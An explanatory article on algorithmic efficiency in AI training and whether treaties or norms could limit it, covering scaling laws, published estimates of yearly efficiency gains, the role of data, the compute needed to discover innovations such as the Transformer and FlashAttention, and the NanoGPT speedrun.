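# Limiting algorithmic efficiency gains in AI by treaty or norms

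## What algorithmic efficiency means

Algorithmic efficiency in AI is the inverse of the computing power ("compute") needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Better algorithms raise efficiency and so, in most measurements, does better training data. *AI software progress*, a running collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, counts both. Efficiency has become a policy issue because many proposals for controlling advanced AI limit compute, and every gain in efficiency lets a developer do more within the same limit. One possible response is to slow these gains through a treaty between states or norms among researchers.

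### Training, inference and two measures of compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, a program feeds the network examples, compares its output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network is trained on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, generally with less compute. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a request to plan a trip.

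Training a leading model takes far more hardware than running it. In *The Closing Window* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026), Peter Barnett writes that training requires 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a copy requires only a few. Most proposals therefore focus on training. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch very small groups of chips to stop people from using it.

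The word "compute" can mean a total or a rate. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second (FLOP/s, which many authors write as FLOPS) measures how fast a set of chips can work, or its hardware capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total as a rough proxy for what a model may be able to do, and the rate as a sign of whether a cluster could carry out a large run.

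The usual reference point for hardware is the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives its peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion for the same number format, but that figure assumes that half the weights are zeros, which the chip can skip. Newer chips are faster, and analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. Each of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s by the method in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

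At its peak rate, one H100 chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand would need about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, a hundred times as many.

### How performance depends on compute

Developers follow pre-training by watching the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows, and the formula for the curve is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

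L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a level that the loss cannot fall below however much compute is used, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. In language models α is small, so even large multiples of compute reduce the loss only modestly. The same kind of law holds for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly weights) inside the model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 per cent, and that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The network runs on every training example, so compute is proportional to parameters times data, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) sets out, and a developer who doubles both needs four times as much compute.

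Scaling laws let developers forecast the results of an expensive training run from cheaper ones. They have held over six orders of magnitude in model size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they are empirical regularities and could break down at untested sizes. They also predict loss, not usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

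### Measuring a gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare improvements on different tasks using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model with training compute C, add an improvement and measure the new performance. Then they estimate C′, the training compute the model would have needed to perform as well without the improvement. The gain is C′/C.

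Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and a new method matches its performance with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The efficiency gain is 10^24 / (2.5 × 10^23) = 4. A thousand H100s running at peak rate would finish training in about three days instead of twelve.

Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting date. If efficiency has risen fourfold since that date, a run of 10^24 physical FLOP amounts to 4 × 10^24 effective FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much compute to get the same result.

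Because the exponent in the scaling law is small, improvements that look minor can save a lot of compute. Suppose α is 0.05, a round number, and a new method cuts the excess loss (the part above the floor) by 5 per cent at every size of run. To match the new method's loss at compute C, the old method needs compute C′ such that C′^(−0.05) = 0.95 · C^(−0.05). This gives C′/C = 0.95^(−20), so the old method needs about 2.8 times as much compute.

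A method of this sort lowers the constant A and leaves α unchanged. The improvement is scale-invariant, with a gain of 2.8 for both a small experiment and the largest run in the world. A method that raises α gives a scale-dependent improvement, so no single number describes its gain. If α rises from 0.05 to 0.06, for example, the gain grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of ten over five such increases.

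The distinction has experimental support, though only in small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs, the standard design in language processing until about 2017, and small Transformers, the design that replaced them. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A current Transformer and one stripped of most refinements since 2017 had almost the same slope. The largest models had under 30 million parameters, so any figure for a frontier run is a long extrapolation.

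Any quoted gain is specific to a particular test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI method for training models on human demonstrations and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time and would have expected a combined gain of almost 22, but the improvements gave about 8 when used together.

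### Kinds of improvement

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from China. The improvements fall into roughly six kinds, which differ in what they save.

Architecture is the layout of the network. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weigh all the earlier pieces directly. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers produced the largest single gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

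An optimiser is the rule that turns each error into changes to the model's weights. AdamW, a common one, keeps running averages of past corrections and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the choice of optimiser affected efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the effect did not appear to change with scale.

Data improvements include filtering out poor text, choosing a better mixture of sources and generating artificial examples. Researchers disagree about how much these improvements contribute. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of at most a factor of three for data selection and call them highly uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suspects that better data accounts for most recent progress, though he concedes that the numbers may not add up. Distillation, in which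 a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes the gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute, but the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Because the teacher must be trained first, distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps leaders advance.

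A developer with a fixed budget must also divide it between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any budget increase into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in work that produced the Chinchilla model, found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so a budget 100 times larger should go to ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Once this correction was public, developers could apply it without extra spending. It is also scale-dependent, since it matters little for small models and more for large ones.

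Exact speed-ups make a computation faster without changing the mathematics. FlashAttention, from 2022, computes the same attention as before but in an order that moves less data between a chip's fast and slow memory. This reduces the FLOP count little or not at all, but the chip does useful work at a higher share of its peak rate, so the same run finishes sooner or needs fewer chips.

The last kind spreads training over many chips. ZeRO, for example, divides the numbers that training must hold in memory among the chips instead of giving every chip a full copy. Other methods reduce how much distant groups of chips must communicate. Like exact speed-ups, these methods do not lower the FLOP total, so on a strict definition they do not raise algorithmic efficiency. They matter here because rules on compute often apply to hardware. If developers could train one large model across many small clusters,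 a rule that covers only big clusters would not apply to that training.

### Why a cap on compute loses its force

A training compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a law or treaty requires developers to report a training run, requires inspectors to monitor it, or forbids it. A rule can also set its threshold in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and so apply to clusters of chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce AI agreements. Compute thresholds are attractive because chips are physical and operations can be counted, while no one can reliably measure danger.

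Training compute is still an imperfect guide to what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on a range of tests. A ban with a threshold between the two would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Thresholds also miss many improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed raised performance on particular tests by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. These enhancements typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a model can improve by using more compute at inference, which a training threshold does not count.

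A fixed cap on training compute limits capability only while algorithmic efficiency stays constant. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, a run at the cap produces a model that once took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the parties must lower the cap to 2.5 × 10^23 to hold capability where it was. Estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from threefold to sixtyfold, so the parties would have to lower the cap often. Enforcing a lower cap is harder than setting one. Barnett points out that as requirements fall, clusters too small or too well hidden for inspectors to detect become sufficient for a dangerous run, and that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough. Consistent with this, Koopmanschap and Barten find that as thresholds fall, finding hidden chips becomes intractable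 before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does.

But research into efficiency uses compute. People have to run experiments to find an improvement and often larger ones to confirm it, and research and development takes the bulk of AI companies' spending on compute. A cap might therefore slow the research that makes it less effective. The size of this effect depends on the kind of improvement. Testing an exact speed-up requires hardware but very few FLOP, since the result is the same by construction, whereas a strongly scale-dependent method may look unremarkable in any experiment small enough to be legal. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most important improvements are scale-dependent, a hard cap on training runs would hold up better than past trends imply, and the case for banning research would be weaker. By contrast, Barnett's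 2025 paper finds that about half of the improvements in his catalogue could have come from experiments under very strict caps. If he is right, states that want a cap to last would have to restrict research as well as chips.

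## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The estimates of threefold to sixtyfold a year come from a handful of studies that do not all measure the same thing. The low figures mostly describe how much pre-training methods improved across the field, while the high ones describe how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a score that someone has already reached.

### Following the cheapest model

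The simpler way to measure the rate is to pick a test score and find the least training compute anyone had used to reach it by each date. These records lie roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, track how much compute models used to reach a given score on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject academic multiple-choice exam. Google's Flan-UL2, in early 2023, was the first model from a major developer to score 15 per cent after a correction for lucky guesses. It used about 10^23.1 FLOP. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. The data end in March 2025, so the compute needed fell at least sixfold a year.

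*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, he fitted a line showing how the compute needed to reach that level fell over time. Averaging the slopes, with weights he chose by judgement, gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall. Taking other research into account, Scher expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

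This method assumes almost nothing about how compute and capability relate, but each line rests on only a few models. In an extreme example from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year, but it is more likely that xAI used far more compute than it had to. The method also selects the lowest figure at every date, so if an analyst underestimates one model's compute, that model sets the record. Because developers tune newer models to the popular tests, some of the measured gain may not carry over to other work.

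### Fitting a curve to all the models

The threefold figure is older. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with their loss on three standard bodies of text. They started from a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants. They then assumed that better methods multiply the effective N by one fixed factor each year and the effective D by another. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the product of the two factors is the yearly gain in efficiency. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year. Most authors round this to three.

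This kind of fit uses far more models than a line through the record-holders, but its result depends on the assumed formula. The formula here assumes that all developers use the same methods in a given year and that the gain is the same at every scale. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the fitted rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues point out that nothing in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

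Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the assumption that all developers have equally good methods. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods need less data to compete, and so use less, the models with the most data tend to have the worst methods, and the fit underestimates how much data helps. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the benefit of extra data, so it comes out too high. If the best developers also use the most data, the estimate comes out too low. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 per cent a year could produce an estimate of 16.5 per cent or 93 per cent.

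Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the fit by Ho and colleagues overstates the rate of progress. The fit gives an exponent β of about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. Taken at face value, this means that the fit overstates the growth rate ninefold, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.12 a year instead of 2.7. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. A rate that slow is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on a broad exam. Ho calculates that this amounts to an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

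*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. It places scores from 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and assumes that

C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Within a family of models that share the same methods and data, only F varies, so the family reveals k. Any further rise among leading models over time counts as a rise in b. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

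The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a factor of 20. Compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the overall progress was attributed to algorithms. The full range is 1 to 50.

In February 2026, after reviewing these studies, Ho estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He presents this as a guess that might change from day to day. It is still the most useful single figure for training, because it is meant to include post-training and does not rely on one dataset.

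### Catching up and moving ahead

The compute needed for a given capability can appear to fall threefold or sixtyfold a year in the same set of models, depending on what is measured. Mertens and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They estimated that methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. But when they counted small developers as well as large ones, the smallest amount of compute used to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell almost 8,000-fold, or roughly sixtyfold a year or more. Even the slower rate is uncertain. All of the shared gain had appeared by mid-2024, and when only major developers are counted, the estimate falls to about twofold in total and could be zero.

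Catching up is faster because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. For example, NVIDIA distilled Minitron 4B from a larger model, and the figure of 10^21.4 FLOP excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

At the frontier, most of the improvement came from more compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold and the MMLU-Pro score rose from 30 to 85 per cent. By the same regression, better methods, both shared and company-specific, would have raised the score to only about 54 per cent without the extra compute. GPT-4.5's compute is an outsider's estimate, but Mertens and colleagues still find that scale dominates at the frontier when they exclude such estimates.

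The right rate to assume for a cap on training compute therefore depends on whether a model with the dangerous capability already exists. If it does, later developers can copy its methods or train on its outputs, so the faster rates apply. If the cap takes effect before such a model exists, developers have nothing to copy, and the slower rates apply.

The measured rate also depends on the direction of the comparison. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho asks whether to measure how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 models, or how much less 2024 methods would need to match 2020 models. The two answers agree only for scale-invariant improvements, which reduce compute by the same factor at every scale. The relevant rate for a treaty meant to keep a very capable model out of reach is the rate at that model's scale, but most of the record-holders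 in these studies are small.

None of the estimates covers post-training well, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Ho lists a gain of roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests from the early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The 2024 estimate does not cover this gain, and Mertens and colleagues exclude reasoning models. Scher includes them, but they use more compute at inference, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute is a shift to inference.

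A separate threefold figure applies only to inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score, using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them. After it also adjusted for falling hardware prices, a decline of about threefold a year remained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.22 from this line of work, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

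Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that the match with the threefold rate for training is a coincidence. He thinks inference needs less and less compute mainly because developers distil ever-better large models into small ones. Developers can also reduce inference compute by training a small model for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Lower inference compute lets people do more with a few chips once they have a model, but it does not show how fast a cap on training becomes less effective.

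### Better data or better algorithms

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe of two models with such similar designs, which is partly why he suspects that better data accounts for most of the gains.

He credits the argument to the researcher Beren Millidge, who made it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam questions that resemble what the tests measure. Millidge adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written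 examples and labels, each take in about $1 billion a year. He admits that his case rests on experience and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute each time.

*pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site in 2026, reports an experiment that separated the gains from data and from training recipes. The researchers took one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 (1.51 per year), and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 per year). Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 per year), well below the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

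Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by a rougher method. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm after the Transformer have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for engineering. Excluding hardware, the gain is about 1.9 times a year. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model.

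These results come from very small models, and the largest real training runs use more than ten million times as much compute as the Patel experiment did. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Many changes to training recipes are meant to keep very large runs stable, and a small experiment cannot show that benefit. But the experiment also left out artificial data and examples written by experts, which developers now buy in quantity. Data probably accounts for a large part of the gain at the frontier too, though its exact share is unknown.

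If so, a limit aimed only at algorithms would miss much of the progress. By the experiment's figures, a ban freezing training recipes in 2019 would have reduced the yearly gain from 1.57 times to 1.51 times. An agreement would also have to cover work on data, which is harder to single out. Filtering web pages and paying doctors to write sample answers are ordinary commercial activities, and anyone can copy a finished dataset. Progress on data has limits, though, because curation draws on a finite stock of text and making artificial data usually requires access to a strong model and the compute to run it.

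### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose that a dangerous model today needs R times as much compute as a treaty's threshold allows, and that the compute it needs falls by a factor of a each year. After t years, it needs R/a^t times the threshold. It fits under the threshold once a^t equals R, so the threshold lasts for

T = ln(R) / ln(a)

years. With R = 100 and a = 3, for example, T is 4.61/1.10, or about 4.2 years.

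| Yearly gain (a) | Source of the rate | Years if R = 10 | Years if R = 100 | Years if R = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57 | *pretraining progress is mostly data* | 5.1 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | MIRI | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

When R is 100, Ho's 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 gives between 1.2 and 6.6 years. R is also unknown, because it depends on how much compute a dangerous model would need.

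Lowering a compute threshold adds little time before developers can reach the capability without crossing it, because the added time grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, a threshold ten times lower lasts one year longer. Slowing the research does more. If the yearly gain fell from 10 times to about 3.2 times, every threshold would last twice as long.

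The formula assumes that past rates will continue under the cap, but they may not. Those rates come from a period of rapid growth in computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that analysts usually count any rise in capability not explained by compute growth as algorithmic progress. If some of the improvements are scale-dependent, part of that progress came from larger runs, and a threshold would last longer than the table suggests. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because runs were getting larger. Under a cap, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well in runs below it.

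## The compute needed to discover an improvement

Researchers working under a compute cap can find new methods only if their experiments fit under it. The best evidence on the size of those experiments is Barnett's catalogue of 36 pre-training innovations. Most of the experiments were small. The innovation that used the most compute took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP in total, so a treaty that only banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP would not have prevented the original work on any of the 36.

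### What 36 innovations took

Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the strongest open models of their time and their developers described the training in detail. He also covered the three earlier models they build on. An innovation qualified, whether or not it was well known, if the developers had used it or had cited it as the inspiration for something they used. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities produced the other 7.

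For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the results. The total includes ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware. The Transformer experiments, for instance, ran on one machine with eight P100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2016. Together they could perform 85 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of what one H100 can do. All the experiments in the paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total.

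A machine with eight H100s is a convenient yardstick because cloud companies rent it out as a unit. Its peak speed is about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, it performs 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP each second and reaches 10^21 FLOP in about 316,000 seconds, or 3.7 days. Real jobs can run a little faster. The instructions on Mintlify for nanochat, the small open project that matches GPT-2, include a logged run of 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds. That is 50 per cent of the 16-bit peak, though the recipe can use faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work. At about $24 an hour, the rate implied by nanochat's costs, the 3.7 days needed for 10^21 FLOP would cost about $2,100.

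The table gives some of Barnett's estimates. The last column converts the operations into time on eight H100s at 40 per cent of peak.

| Innovation | What it changes | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware capacity (trillion FLOP/s) | Time on 8 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | Optimiser | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | Architecture | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Order of the computation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 2.3 days |
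| Multi-head latent attention | Memory that attention needs | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not given | 19 months |
| ZeRO | Division of training among chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Does not apply |

### Operations and capacity are separate bottlenecks

A group with few chips can compensate by running them for longer. Eight H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of peak perform about 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the total compute reported for 29 of the 36 innovations. But a longer run on a few chips cannot test whether a method works across hundreds of chips at once.

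ZeRO is a method of this kind. To test it, engineers run a few training steps on a large cluster and check that each chip needs less memory and that the cluster stays fast. As with an exact speed-up, they do not have to finish training a model. The test takes a negligible number of operations, but the hardware in the original paper was equivalent to about 50 H100s. PTD-P, a 2021 method that combines three ways of dividing a model among chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

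Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Eight of them are exact speed-ups or parallel training methods, and the other is SentencePiece, a tool that splits text into units a model can process. Some exact methods have larger totals because their inventors chose to train full models as a demonstration. FlashAttention's inventors, for example, used 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, but they could have shown that the method was correct with much less.

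A cap on hardware most restricts the development of parallel training methods, but these methods matter least to a developer who obeys the cap, since someone with eight chips has few to split training across. They would matter to a government with a large hidden cluster, or to a developer who wanted to join many small, distant clusters into one. Barnett did not estimate the compute needed to develop methods for joining distant clusters and lists this as a subject for later work.

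### What a cap would have ruled out

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Limiting total operations to the training compute of GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would need support from other measures, such as laws.

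Under a cap on operations, a regulator would give each researcher or company a budget, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, and enforce it through cloud providers or through counters built into the chips. Under a cap on hardware, the regulator would limit how many chips each could own, using a registry and a way to verify where each chip is. Eight H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days, so a cap of eight chips would allow about eight times as many operations as the monthly budget. Repeating the experiments behind multi-head latent attention would take 13 years on the monthly budget and 19 months on the eight chips.

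Barnett compares each cap with the total compute used by all the experiments in a paper. A threshold on single training runs would be looser than the caps he simulates, because a researcher could stay below it by doing many small runs.

Half of the 36 innovations would have passed a cap of 10^21 FLOP, but this is weaker evidence against caps than it first appears, because nine of those 18 needed almost no operations. Of the 27 that involved substantial training, only 9 used less than 10^21 FLOP. For the hardware cap, Barnett has figures for 23 innovations, of which 13 or 14 would have fit on eight H100s. Ten of the 13 without a figure used more than 10^22 FLOP, so most of their inventors probably had bigger clusters. The two caps would also have stopped different innovations, and only 10 to 12 of the 36 would clearly have passed both.

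Counting innovations also treats a minor change as equal to a major one. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest gains come from methods that do little or nothing at small scale and that took a lot of compute to develop. He and his colleagues tested several methods on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5: FlashAttention, a way of encoding word positions, and a way of keeping signals inside the network at a steady size. He puts the gain from the Transformer at 10 to 50 in large models.

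Barnett's figures support part of this argument. Josephson attributes DeepSeek-V3's efficiency to multi-head latent attention, low-precision training and a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. In Barnett's catalogue, the papers behind these three innovations used between 1.1 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP each, about a hundred times the GPT-2 cap. But the Transformer, Josephson's most important example, needed some of the least compute in the catalogue. Its gain grows with scale, but it already beat its rivals in experiments that eight H100s could repeat in an afternoon. A strict cap would therefore probably have blocked several valuable innovations but not the Transformer, the most valuable one.

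Barnett and Josephson also disagree about American export controls on AI chips. Barnett expects little effect on algorithmic progress in rival states, since those states already have enough hardware for this kind of research. Josephson expects the controls to slow the discovery of methods that work only at scale, but not to stop progress.

### Errors in both directions

Published papers describe the experiments that worked, so Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration. They also leave out the earlier research each paper built on and most of the larger runs that later confirmed the methods. The totals therefore underestimate the compute that researchers used.

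These figures may still overstate the compute researchers needed, because the leading laboratories had plenty of it and little reason to save it. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and turn to ideas that take little compute to test.

Both errors are hard to measure, but the catalogue can be used to estimate how much they could matter. The number of innovations that fit under 10^21 FLOP would fall from 18 to 14 if the true requirements were ten times the reported ones, and rise to 24 if they were a tenth. The count changes slowly because the totals are spread over five orders of magnitude and the nine innovations that needed negligible compute fit under the limit in any case. Barnett's main conclusion therefore holds even with fairly large errors in the totals.

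The catalogue's omissions are harder to correct for. It leaves out unpublished methods from closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which do the largest experiments. It also leaves out post-training methods, although developers have been spending more and more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. The catalogue also has a smaller bias towards a developer's own work, since DeepSeek created 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3.

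### Growing requirements

Caps may work better in future, because experiments are getting bigger. Among innovations that used substantial compute, total operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing speed per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year over the same period, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips.

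If these trends continue to 2028, discovering the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that require substantial training will take 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The caps would be 10 to 100 times lower than the resources developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The trend has two possible explanations, with different consequences for a treaty. Researchers may have used up the ideas that small experiments can reveal, in which case a cap would become more effective each year. Or they may have run bigger experiments because they had bigger clusters, and could go back to small ones under a cap. Barnett finds that total operations and hardware capacity rise together across the catalogue, and he thinks larger clusters explain at least part of the growth. A public contest on fixed hardware offers some evidence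 that small experiments still produce new ideas.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, which programmers run through a public code repository called *Modded-NanoGPT*. Entrants use eight H100s to train a language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on web text the model has not seen. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached that loss in 45 minutes in May 2024 with his reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

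Entrants may change the architecture, the optimiser and almost anything else, but not the stream of training or test text. Because results vary between runs, an entrant who changes the learning method must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1 per cent, that the average loss meets the target. The rules also ban some compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but require very long preparation.

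According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to about 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up. The human record later fell to 79.7 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that an AI system then reached 77.5 seconds. Researchers have also begun to use the contest's old records as test problems for AI, as in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025).

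A run of 79.7 seconds at 40 per cent of peak throughput uses about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP. A budget equal to GPT-2's training compute, 10^21 FLOP, would cover about 4,000 such runs, not counting the time needed to prepare each one.

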